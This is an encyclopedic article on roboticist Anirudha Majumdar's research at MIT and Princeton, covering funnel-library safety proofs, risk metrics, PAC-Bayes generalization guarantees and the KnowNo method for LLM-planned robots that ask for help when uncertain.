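# Anirudha Majumdar: career and research from MIT to Princeton's Intelligent Robot Motion Lab

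## Penn and MIT: proving that an aircraft will miss obstacles (to 2016)

Anirudha Majumdar is a roboticist at Princeton University, where he is an associate professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering and heads the Intelligent Robot Motion Lab (IRoM Lab). In 2026, according to Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’* (2026), the university made him and his colleague Aimy Wissa the first co-directors of Princeton Robotics, an initiative that connects robotics research across the campus. Most of his research is about how to know that a robot will be safe somewhere new. A drone that has flown a thousand times through one forest, for example, will eventually fly through another, where the trees are in different places and the wind is different.

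A *policy* is the rule or trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A thermostat's policy is very simple, since it just reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof that a robot stays safe under every disturbance within stated bounds, given a model of its dynamics (the equations for how it moves). For example, an engineer might prove that a lift cable will hold any load up to 1,000 kg, but the proof is only as reliable as her figures for the steel. A *statistical guarantee* uses sample data to bound how often a robot will fail, with a stated level of confidence. For example, a factory might test a few hundred light bulbs from a batch and conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 2% of the batch are duds. Majumdar worked on worst-case guarantees up to 2016 and turned to statistical ones afterwards.

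### Training

Majumdar studied mechanical engineering and mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania, where he took his bachelor's degree in 2011, and completed a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 2016, according to his biography for the Carnegie Mellon seminar *Robots That Know When They Don't Know*. At Penn he spent four years in KodLab, the research group of the roboticist Daniel Koditschek, and also worked with humanoid robots on the university's team for RoboCup, the robot football competition. He first came to MIT as a visiting undergraduate in Russ Tedrake's lab, the Robot Locomotion Group. Mark Tobenkin, a lab member, helped him with his first sums-of-squares program, a type of computation that became the basis of his doctorate.

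Tedrake supervised both of Majumdar's MIT theses. The master's thesis, *Robust online motion planning with reachable sets* (2013), already contains the core idea, which Majumdar tested on a simulated plane in a two-dimensional forest with a bounded crosswind. The doctoral thesis, *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016), applies it to a real airplane among real obstacles.

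The members of his doctoral committee, Tomás Lozano-Pérez, Emilio Frazzoli and Claire Tomlin, had all worked on related ideas. Lozano-Pérez had helped invent a way of planning backwards from a goal through regions from which success was guaranteed. Frazzoli had built flight plans out of stored manoeuvres. Tomlin had computed the sets of states that a vehicle can reach, using equations that become very hard to solve beyond five or six dimensions. Koditschek had also contributed to this line of work with a 1999 paper, written with Robert Burridge and Alfred Rizzi, that brought into robotics the picture of controllers as funnels, each emptying into the next.

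### How a funnel library works

An airplane flying fast through clutter has a fraction of a second to react after detecting an obstacle, and gusts will push it off its planned path. Many planners of the time found a path that missed the obstacles but did not account for how far the vehicle might stray from it. Majumdar did the lengthy computations before take-off, when there is time for them, leaving a much smaller problem to solve in flight.

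The offline work begins with building a library of manoeuvres. For each one, a numerical optimizer finds control inputs that take a model of the robot from its starting state to a chosen end state. Varying the end state produces turns, climbs and straight runs. Each manoeuvre then gets a feedback controller, which measures how far the robot has drifted from the plan and corrects for it.

A funnel is a region around a planned manoeuvre that the robot provably never leaves while its controller runs, as long as disturbances stay within given bounds. The region lies in the space of the robot's possible states. For an airplane, this space has 12 dimensions, because it takes 12 numbers to give the airplane's position and orientation and how fast each is changing.

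To find a funnel, Majumdar looked for a *Lyapunov function*, V(t, x), which works as a measure of how far the state x has strayed from the plan at time t. The funnel at time t is then a level set of that function: all the states where V(t, x) is no greater than some limit ρ(t). The condition that makes it a funnel is short:

whenever V = ρ, dV/dt < dρ/dt.

When the airplane is on the funnel's wall, the condition requires V to grow more slowly than the limit, so the airplane cannot cross to the outside. If the inequality holds for every disturbance within the bounds, nobody has to simulate the gusts one by one. A very wide funnel would satisfy the condition but overlap every tree, so the optimizer searches for the smallest one it can find.

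The condition covers infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them one by one. *Sums-of-squares programming* avoids this problem if the dynamics and V are polynomials. The condition then requires that certain other polynomials never be negative. Deciding that exactly is intractable in general, but a polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² + 4xy + 5y² equals (x + 2y)² + y², so it can't fall below zero. Searching for such a rewriting amounts to searching for a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which standard software can do by *semidefinite programming*, a well-understood type of optimization. A successful search proves that the condition holds, but a failed one is inconclusive, because some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares.

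The proof applies only to a polynomial model of the robot, because Majumdar replaced its true equations with a third-degree approximation around each manoeuvre. To save computation, he also checked the condition only at sampled moments (10 for the airplane). He acknowledged that this shortcut does not give an exact certificate, though earlier numerical examples suggested that the loss was small.

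During the flight, the planner goes through the stored funnels in order of preference. An airplane flies the same way at one end of a room as at the other, so the planner can shift a funnel sideways, forwards or up and down without redoing the proof. For each funnel, it solves a small optimization problem to look for a shift that puts the airplane's current state inside the inlet and keeps the whole funnel clear of the obstacles. If no funnel meets both conditions, the airplane falls back on a failsafe such as gliding to a stop. One funnel can follow another if every state at the outlet of the first fits, after a shift, into the inlet of the second. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) starts from a formulation close to the one in the paper version of the thesis, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*,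 and adds a constraint on the outlet so that funnels with matching endpoints can be chained without a check in flight.

A planner that uses funnels can choose a safer path than one that considers only distance from obstacles. Majumdar gives the example of a drone in a forest that can either roll sharply and miss the trees by a wide margin, or fly straight and miss them by a narrow one. A planner that considers only distance will choose the roll. But a hard roll leaves the drone much more exposed to gusts and to small errors in its starting state, so the funnel around the roll is wide and may touch a tree. The funnel around straight flight may fit through the gap, in which case the drone can be proved to miss the trees.

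He tested this in simulation on a ground vehicle whose speed could be anywhere from 9 to 11 metres per second. Across 100 random obstacle fields, he compared the funnel planner with one that had the same 20 manoeuvres and always took the path with the most clearance. The vehicle travelled clearly farther before hitting something when it used the funnel planner.

The aircraft still hit things, and a funnel library does not guarantee that a safe funnel will exist. In MIT News' *Drones dodge obstacles* (January 2016), Majumdar said that a big enough library guarantees a clear route. He proved a narrower claim in his thesis: a simulated quadrotor's planner would always find a clear funnel, so the craft could fly forever, but only in forests where the obstacles are small enough and far enough apart.

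### The airplane experiments

The hardware was a radio-controlled airplane that weighed 76.6 grams and had a wingspan of 44 cm. Majumdar built a 12-state model of it. He measured some parameters directly, hanging the airplane from a digital fish scale to find the propeller's thrust, and fitted others to data from 15 to 20 test flights, each lasting well under a second. A rubber-band launcher threw the airplane across a room at 4 to 5 metres per second.

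He first tested whether a funnel computed from the model would hold for the real aircraft. He estimated the range of starting states from about 50 launches. The funnel for a left-bending manoeuvre then took about an hour to compute. He flew the manoeuvre 30 times, and the aircraft stayed inside the funnel throughout every flight.

That's a good result, but 30 successes in 30 independent tries are enough on their own to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the airplane leaves the funnel on fewer than about one flight in ten. Any stronger claim has to come from the proof, and the flights are evidence that the model behind the proof was close to right. This funnel was also not fully worst-case. Majumdar computed it for the model exactly as fitted, with no allowance for wind or modelling error, and he left out the limits on how far the control surfaces can move because the controller rarely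 reached them on this manoeuvre.

Then came the obstacles. The library grew to 40 manoeuvres, and Majumdar set up 15 courses out of poles and a hoop. The hoop was 90 cm across, which leaves 23 cm on either side of an airplane that passes exactly through the middle. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after the airplane had cleared the launcher, and it picked one funnel for the whole flight because the room was too short for a second, so the chaining of funnels stayed in simulation. The airplane got through 14 of the 15 courses. (On a few launches, usually botched ones, the planner found no usable funnel and the airplane glided to a halt. Majumdar repeated those.)

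On the remaining course, the airplane clipped a pole near the end of its flight. The planner had chosen one of a few manoeuvres that were more aggressive than the one he had validated, and the controller commanded much more from the control surfaces than they could deliver. The funnel computation had assumed that this would not happen.

The mathematics was correct, but one of its assumptions was false. Any worst-case guarantee has this weakness, because it covers only the disturbances the modeller included, and nothing in the proof shows what was left out. Majumdar knew how to include the control limits, and the thesis describes two methods. One checks every combination of saturated and unsaturated controls, which means 81 conditions for the airplane's four inputs. The other needs far fewer conditions but gives a more conservative funnel. He used neither, to save computing time, and wrote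 that in hindsight a more careful treatment would have included the limits.

The flights also relied heavily on equipment outside the airplane. A motion-capture system tracked the airplane and the obstacles 120 times a second, and a desktop-class computer on the ground did all the planning. An airplane outdoors would have to find trees with its own sensors, which sometimes miss one. In the last chapter, Majumdar conceded that such a perception system would allow probabilistic guarantees at best, and he left those to future work.

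### Larger robots: DSOS and SDSOS

The method was also limited to systems with few variables, because the matrix in a sums-of-squares program grows quickly as variables are added. For a polynomial of degree six, it has 455 rows with 12 variables and 2,300 rows with 22. Majumdar estimated that his method was practical up to roughly 10 to 15 state dimensions, which is enough for an airplane but far too few for a humanoid robot.

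With Amir Ali Ahmadi, an optimization specialist who had also earned his doctorate at MIT, he developed two substitutes that require less computation. They presented these at a conference in 2014 and gave the full theory in Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*. The original method is computationally demanding because it requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Both substitutes impose a stricter condition. *DSOS programming* requires the matrix to be diagonally dominant, which means that the diagonal entry in every row must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Such a matrix never has negative eigenvalues, and a computer can search for one by linear programming, which is much faster.

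However, the stricter test rejects some polynomials that are never negative. The earlier example, x² + 4xy + 5y², has the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), and it fails the DSOS test because the diagonal entry in the top row, 1, is smaller than the 2 beside it. *SDSOS programming* allows the variables to be rescaled first, and this polynomial then passes. It requires second-order cone programming, which is a little slower than linear programming but still much faster than semidefinite programming.

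Majumdar measured the trade-off on a chain of pendulum links balanced upright. He used each method to find a region of starting states from which the controller provably brings the chain back to balance. The last column gives the highest value V can reach inside that region, relative to the sums-of-squares result.

| Method | Time, 12 states | Time, 22 states | Proven level, 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
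| Sums of squares (faster of two solvers) | 1,526.5 s | out of memory | 1 |
| SDSOS | 25.9 s | 1,275.6 s | 0.79 |
| DSOS | 9.7 s | 823.2 s | 0.09 |

SDSOS seems to offer the better trade-off, but the region shrinks in all 12 dimensions, so its volume falls by much more than 21%. The error is at least on the safe side. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) lists both methods among those whose solutions satisfy every constraint but may not be optimal. A conservative funnel is wider than necessary, so the planner will reject gaps that the robot could have flown through.

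With these methods, Majumdar could handle systems of 30 to 50 dimensions. The 50-dimensional system was a network of oscillators, and the 30-dimensional one was a model of Atlas, the humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. For Atlas, SDSOS programming produced a controller that balances the robot on its right toe. Each round of the computation took about four and a half minutes, and four or five rounds were enough. Ordinary sums-of-squares programming ran out of memory on the same problem. But this was a simulation of one balancing task, with the toe pinned to the ground, and Majumdar called it a first step towards funnel libraries for humanoids. It also ignored the limits on the robot's motors, the same kind of omission that had caused the airplane to hit a pole.

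Proofs of this type are still hard to scale to systems with many dimensions. *SCORE* (2026) reports a test on a simple linear system with a ten-minute time limit, in which ordinary sums-of-squares programming failed at 20 dimensions, while a method that provides only statistical certification handled 500.

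## Stanford and the first years of the Princeton lab (2016–2022)

After his doctorate, Majumdar spent a year (2016–2017) as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab with Marco Pavone, a roboticist in the university's aeronautics and astronautics department. In his earlier work on funnels, he had treated every manoeuvre as either provably safe or unusable, but at Stanford he worked on robots that can't rule out every bad outcome and have to choose between risks.

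### Measuring risk

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone proposed axioms that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy. A robot that plans under uncertainty usually assigns a cost to each possible outcome and picks the plan with the lowest average cost. But a plan with a low average cost can still carry a small chance of disaster, such as a self-driving car crashing. Planning only for the worst case is too cautious, since a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive.

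A *risk metric* turns an uncertain cost into a single number. Average cost and worst-case cost are both risk metrics. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between them. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases, where the designer chooses α.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The long route costs $10 every time. The short route costs $5 on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth the robot falls down some steps and the trip costs $55. Both routes cost $10 on average. Over the worst 10% of trips, the CVaR is $10 for the long route and $55 for the short one, so a robot that minimizes CVaR will take the long route. The CVaR can depend heavily on α. Over the worst 20% of trips, the short route's CVaR is $30, because half of those trips cost $55 and half cost $5.

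To decide which risk metrics are sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes every owner leave a deposit to cover any costs the robot might incur. The risk metric sets the size of the deposit. They assume that all costs are monetary and adapt six axioms from finance.

| Axiom | What it means for the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit. |
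| Translation invariance | A fixed fee of $100 on top of the uncertain costs raises the deposit by exactly $100. |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, since this is like changing the currency. |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails. |
| Comonotone additivity | If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, neither offsets the other, and the joint deposit equals the sum. |
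| Law invariance | Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit. |

Average cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six, but some popular metrics, such as the average cost plus its variance, don't. Suppose that in four equally likely outcomes, controller A has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and controller B has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. A is never worse than B, but its average plus variance is 3.75 and B's is 3.44, so the robot would choose B because B's costs vary less. Another common metric, value at risk, is the cost that the robot will exceed with probability at most α. It violates subadditivity and ignores how far costs can rise above that threshold. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

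The metrics that satisfy all six axioms are the *distortion risk metrics*, a class that finance researchers had already studied. Every one of them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα), with α running from 0 to 1.

Here Z is the uncertain cost, ρ(Z) is the risk, and the weights ν add up to 1. A designer who accepts the axioms therefore only has to decide how much weight to put on the worst 1% of cases, the worst 10%, and so on.

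Majumdar and Pavone were unsure that all six axioms apply to every task. Subadditivity makes sense for a pair of robots. But a humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do one without the other, so it's unclear what spreading the risk would mean. Assuming that costs can be expressed in money is also a strong assumption, because applying the axioms requires pricing not only a broken propeller, which is easy, but also an injured pedestrian.

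In a task with many steps, a robot that applies CVaR to the total cost may at first reject a plan that it would accept one step later, no matter what happened in that step. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this inconsistency by assessing risk one step at a time and nesting the results, though this makes the final number harder to interpret.

### The driving game

One way to choose a risk metric is to learn it from people. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) inferred ten people's attitudes to risk from how they played a simulated driving game. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer people's goals from their behavior, usually on the assumption that they minimize average cost.

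The study instead modeled each driver with a *coherent* risk metric, which only has to satisfy the first four axioms in the table. Such a metric equals the average cost under the most pessimistic probability distribution in some set. A driver whose set contains only the true distribution is risk-neutral, while one whose set contains every possible distribution plans for the worst case. The algorithm starts with every distribution in the set, then uses each of the driver's actions to rule out distributions under which the action's average cost would have been too high.

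Participants used a joystick to follow a lead car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the lead car made one of five moves at random. It carried on as before 65% of the time, sped up sharply 2.5% of the time, slowed down sharply 2.5% of the time, and otherwise made one of two sideways moves. Participants knew the moves but not their probabilities, and a timer on the screen counted down to the next move. One minute of driving was used to fit the model and another to test it.

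The most cautious driver dropped well back just before each move, in case the lead car slowed down, and then closed the gap. The boldest stayed close throughout. For eight of the ten participants, Majumdar and colleagues predicted the following distance more accurately than a risk-neutral model did, with errors up to about 30% smaller, though some of the gains were tiny, such as an error of 2.6 instead of 2.7. For one participant the error doubled, from 5.6 to 11.6, because a minute of driving had ruled out almost none of the distributions. In a 2017 follow-up, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues found that modelling risk helped most in scenarios where a collision was possible.

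Majumdar also worked with Singh and Pavone on a motion planner that uses contraction theory, the study of systems whose trajectories converge. The planner puts a safe tube around any path it produces in flight, so the robot doesn't need a stored library of manoeuvres.

### Princeton and PAC-Bayes control

In 2017 Majumdar joined Princeton's Department of Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering as an assistant professor and started the IRoM Lab. Much of the lab's early work was on robots that use a learned policy to steer from camera or depth sensor data.

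Funnels don't suit these robots because a funnel proof needs equations for everything that affects the robot's motion, and a camera-guided robot's motion depends on what its camera sees. The proof would have to cover how every possible forest appears in the camera's images and how a large neural network responds to those images. Majumdar had avoided this problem at MIT by using motion capture. His proof that a quadrotor could fly forever had also assumed small, widely spaced obstacles. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) points out that real environments rarely meet such conditions, and that the equivalent conditions for a robot that picks up objects are unclear.

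To solve this, they replaced the model of the environment with a sample of environments, and the worst-case guarantee with a statistical one. They used mathematics from the theory of *generalization*, which in robotics is how well a policy performs in environments outside its training data. A *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives an upper limit on a randomized policy's average cost in new environments, based on its cost in the sampled ones.

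The designer starts with N sampled environments, such as 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, and a cost between 0 and 1 for each run. If a crash costs 1 and a safe run costs 0, the average cost is simply the crash rate. Before looking at the sample, the designer also chooses a *prior*, P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. For example, it might give equal weight to 50 candidates. The computer then tries the policies in the sampled environments and searches for a new distribution, P, that makes the right-hand side of this inequality as small as possible:

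C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

The robot draws its policy at random from P. C_S(P) is the average cost in the sampled environments, and C_D(P) is the average cost in new ones, which nobody can measure directly. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.01 there is at most a 1% chance that an unrepresentative sample produced a false bound.

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from the prior. This complexity term guards against overfitting. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right, but her eleventh guess is no more likely to be right than anyone else's. Similarly, the best of a huge number of candidate policies may just have been lucky with the sample. KL is zero if P is the same as the prior, and about 3.9 if P puts all its weight on one of 50 policies that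 the prior weights equally.

For example, if N = 1,000, δ = 0.01, KL = 5 and the average cost in the sample is 0.10, then 2√N/δ is about 6,325, and its natural logarithm is about 8.75. Adding 5 and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0069, and the square root of that is 0.083. Adding the average cost gives a bound of about 0.18, so the robot would crash in at most 18% of new environments on average. With 10,000 environments, the added term would fall from 0.083 to 0.027. Majumdar and colleagues use this formula for the search but calculate the final bound from a tighter version, which would give about 0.16 here.

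### Drone and robot experiments

They first tried the method in simulation, where a ground vehicle with a depth sensor had to get past 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The 50 candidate policies were simple rules for turning away from nearby obstacles. The bounds in this table hold with 99% confidence.

| Sampled environments | Upper bound on crash rate | Estimated true crash rate |
|---|---|---|
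| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data barely changed how well the vehicle drove, but it allowed a much stronger guarantee.

The next test was a simulated arm that used a neural network to grasp objects. After training on 2,000 objects, the arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new ones. The same network trained without the complexity term succeeded on about 78%, so the term seems to have improved the policy as well as making the proof possible.

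The hardware test, in the extended 2020 version of the paper, used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram cross between a quadrotor and an airplane. The drone flew at 2 metres per second through a netted area, where it had to avoid large cylinders for five seconds and then land safely. Majumdar and colleagues derived a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% from 1,000 simulated courses. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

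That result fits the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it closely. The 18 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% for the true success rate. The guarantee also strictly applies only to courses like the simulated ones, so it carries over to the real drone only if the simulator is accurate. The drone had no obstacle sensor of its own; a computer on the ground used positions from a motion-capture system to calculate what a depth sensor would have shown.

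Two further papers from 2020 extended the method. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) learned the prior, which strongly affects the bound, from human demonstrations. A person guided a simulated arm with a 3D mouse, a network learned to imitate the range of actions shown, and the PAC-Bayes search then adjusted the result in a new set of environments. According to Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory*, a real arm running the learned policies picked up 25 different mugs by the rim, and it pushed boxes successfully in 93% of easier trials and 80% of harder ones. In the other paper, Sushant Veer and Majumdar returned to choosing among ready-made manoeuvres, but used a vision-based policy to do so. In simulation, a four-legged robot using this approach crossed 80% of the unseen rough terrains.

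Majumdar told Princeton that the guarantees ranged from about 80% to 95%, and that for a drone in a real environment "95% probably isn't good enough". Much higher guarantees require a lot of data. With the KL and δ from the earlier illustration, guaranteeing a 99.9% success rate under the tighter formula would require about 15,000 sampled environments, with no crashes in any of them.

### When new environments differ from the sample

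The main assumption behind all these bounds is that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If a drone has trained only in calm air, its guarantee no longer applies when the wind picks up. In response, the lab worked on training policies that tolerate some change and on detecting when a change has happened.

*PAC-Bayes Control* includes a bound that holds for every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the original. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on simulated courses whose obstacles were, on average, 11 cm larger in radius than those in training. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 93.0% for a policy that only had to handle the original distribution. The vehicle succeeded on about 92% of the harder courses. To use the bound, someone has to specify in advance how different the new environments might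 be. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) describes a related approach, in which an algorithm generates difficult environments and trains the policy to perform well on average under the worst distribution in a set.

Detecting a shift does not require such a forecast. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) start with a policy that has a PAC-Bayes bound on its average loss, then record its losses in a few new environments. If the average loss exceeds the bound by more than chance can plausibly explain, the robot is probably somewhere that its training did not cover. If conditions have not changed and the original bound holds, the probability that the average loss over n new environments exceeds the bound by at least τ is at most exp(−2nτ²). For example,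 if the bound is 0.10 and the robot fails three times in a row, τ is 0.9 and the probability is at most 0.8%.

In one experiment, a robot arm trained on mugs had to pick up bowls, and the detector flagged the change after three attempts. In another, a fan blew air at a drone at up to about 5 metres per second. The drone's policy used only depth images, which don't show wind, so a detector that relied only on the policy's output would have missed the change. The lab's detector flagged it at the highest fan setting, after ten flights.

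The detector also ignores changes that don't affect the task. Farid and colleagues simulated courses that looked different from the training ones but were no harder for the drone. Two standard detectors raised an alarm on 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while theirs did so on 0.1%. But it can miss moderate changes. When they narrowed the gaps between real obstacles, ten flights gave 81% confidence that anything had changed, short of the 95% threshold. The detector also can't respond until the robot performs badly, which is a serious drawback if that means crashing.

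### The limits of a sensor

PAC-Bayes control gives a minimum level of performance for one learned policy. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) instead asked what the best performance is that any policy could achieve with a given sensor, however large the network or fast the computer. They mention the dispute between Tesla, which favours cameras alone for self-driving cars, and Waymo, which uses many kinds of sensor. If using only cameras imposes a minimum crash rate, more training cannot reduce the rate below that minimum.

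Their limit depends on two quantities. One is R₀, the best success rate that the robot could achieve with no sensor at all. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the true state of the world, which measures how much the reading reveals. For a task with a single decision, the success rate can't exceed the largest p for which

KL(p‖R₀) ≤ I,

where KL now compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities p and R₀. As an illustration, suppose a robot would succeed half the time blindfolded, and its sensor provides 0.1 units of information, about a seventh of what a yes-or-no answer can provide. Then no policy can succeed more than about 72% of the time. For longer tasks, the calculation works backwards from the last step.

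R₀ matters because some tasks hardly need a sensor. In one example, a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava, and moving left, right and right again gets it there from every starting position. This fixed sequence earns an average reward of 3.425. Majumdar and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 3.5 for a sensor that returns pure noise, so the limit is nearly exact in this case.

They also compared two simulated depth sensors on a robot that had to choose one of ten manoeuvres to get past six obstacles. With a sensor that measures distance along only five rays, no policy can succeed more than 79% of the time (with 95% confidence). A neural network with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86% of the time. This proves that the 50-ray sensor is better for the task, and an engineer with the five-ray sensor would know to replace it instead of training a larger network. But the proof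 requires an accurate model of the sensor's errors and a finite list of actions. The algorithm also has to go through every possible sequence of actions, so the limits are hard to compute for long tasks.

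## Language models and Google DeepMind (2023–2026)

In the IRoM Lab's early experiments, each robot had one fixed task, such as avoiding obstacles or picking up a mug. By 2023, researchers were also building robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Many of these robots use an *LLM planner*, a large language model (LLM) that chooses the robot's next step from the instruction. These robots can fail in new ways, because people give ambiguous instructions and LLMs sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. For example, a kitchen robot told to put the bowl in the microwave might find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and choosing the metal one could start a fire.

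*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask a person when it is unsure. The lead author, Allen Ren, was a graduate student at Princeton, and Majumdar was the senior author. In Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?*, Majumdar said that robots could act unsafely if they blindly followed an LLM's plans, so "we need our LLM-based robots to know when they don't know". He made the same case more broadly in a talk at Stanford in October 2023, arguing that learned systems lack formal assurances in new situations and that perception systems can fail to identify unfamiliar objects.

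### How KnowNo works

The planner receives a prompt that lists the objects near the robot, gives the instruction and shows a few examples from other situations. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". KnowNo then presents the options as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability that the planner assigns to each letter. Scoring whole sentences would work badly because extra words tend to lower a sentence's probability.

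The robot can't rely on these probabilities directly, since an LLM may assign 90% probability to answers that are wrong half the time. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It uses calibration examples, situations where a person has already marked the right answer.

Suppose a designer wants the robot to succeed 90% of the time and has 99 calibration examples. She takes the probability the planner gave to the right answer in each example and sorts these from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.15, that becomes the threshold, and in new situations the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Given the microwave instruction, the planner might assign 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl and much less to the other three options. The robot would keep both bowls as options and ask which one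 to use. If the counter held only the plastic bowl and the planner gave it 0.93, the robot would keep only that option and go ahead without asking.

This works because the new situation is drawn from the same distribution as the 99 examples. The probability the planner assigns to the right answer is equally likely to rank in any of 100 places, so there is a 90% chance that it ranks in the top 90 and the right answer stays in the set. In general, with N examples and a permitted failure rate of ε, the threshold is the probability in place (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the right answer is missing from the set.

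The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so the rate for her particular set may be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. For a permitted failure rate of 15%, this means calibrating for a rate of about 11%. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

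In a longer task, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't independent samples. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole task as one example and scoring it by the lowest probability the planner assigned to any correct step, which let them use a single threshold for the entire task.

A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on how often a policy might fail. KnowNo lets the designer choose the failure rate, but the robot must ask more questions to achieve a lower one. A surgical robot would need a much lower rate than one that tidies a living room.

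### How much help the robots needed

A simulated arm rearranged blocks and bowls following instructions that were vague about the object, the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials of each method in each setting. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities without calibration, adding options to the set until their combined probability passes a chosen level. At some success rates, KnowNo needed as much as 24% less human help than Simple Set. Asking the planner whether it was certain also worked well at some success rates, but did not let the user choose the rate.

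They then used two real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target of 75% and 50 trials per method. A mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects in drawers or bins, with a target of 85%. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set in simulation until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's.

| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with human help |
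|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo made the robots much more reliable, but they were still far from independent. The toy-food robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its trials. The kitchen robot finished only 76% of its tasks, even though 87% of its plans were right, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out.

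These 2023 results are based on Google's PaLM 2. A better LLM should need less help, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the LLM's quality. When Ren and colleagues switched to OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, 87% of the kitchen plans were still right, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

### What KnowNo takes for granted

Like the lab's PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee applies only if new situations come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Ren and colleagues suggested that a robot could collect its calibration examples from the people it will work for, such as members of a household.

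They also assumed that the text given to the planner describes the scene correctly. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the planner won't detect any ambiguity and the robot won't ask. And they assumed that people answer faithfully, though a distracted person might choose the wrong bowl.

Two later papers, both from 2024, dealt with parts of this. One, by Justin Lidard, Majumdar and three others, extended the approach to robots that have to predict what a person intends to do. The other, *LBAP*, describes a planner that adds a feasibility check for each action to KnowNo.

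But the main problems remain unsolved, according to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Majumdar co-wrote. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to define which situations fall outside its training data. Robots that ask too often can overwhelm the people who answer. Measuring a robot's uncertainty is also unlikely to catch every dangerous situation, since a robot can be quite sure what someone wants and not realize that doing it would cause harm.

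### The post at Google DeepMind

Much of Majumdar's research on that last problem has been with Google DeepMind. The KnowNo paper lists his affiliations as Princeton and Google DeepMind, so the connection goes back at least to 2023. In the biography for his October 2024 seminar at Carnegie Mellon, he described the job as a part-time research scientist position.

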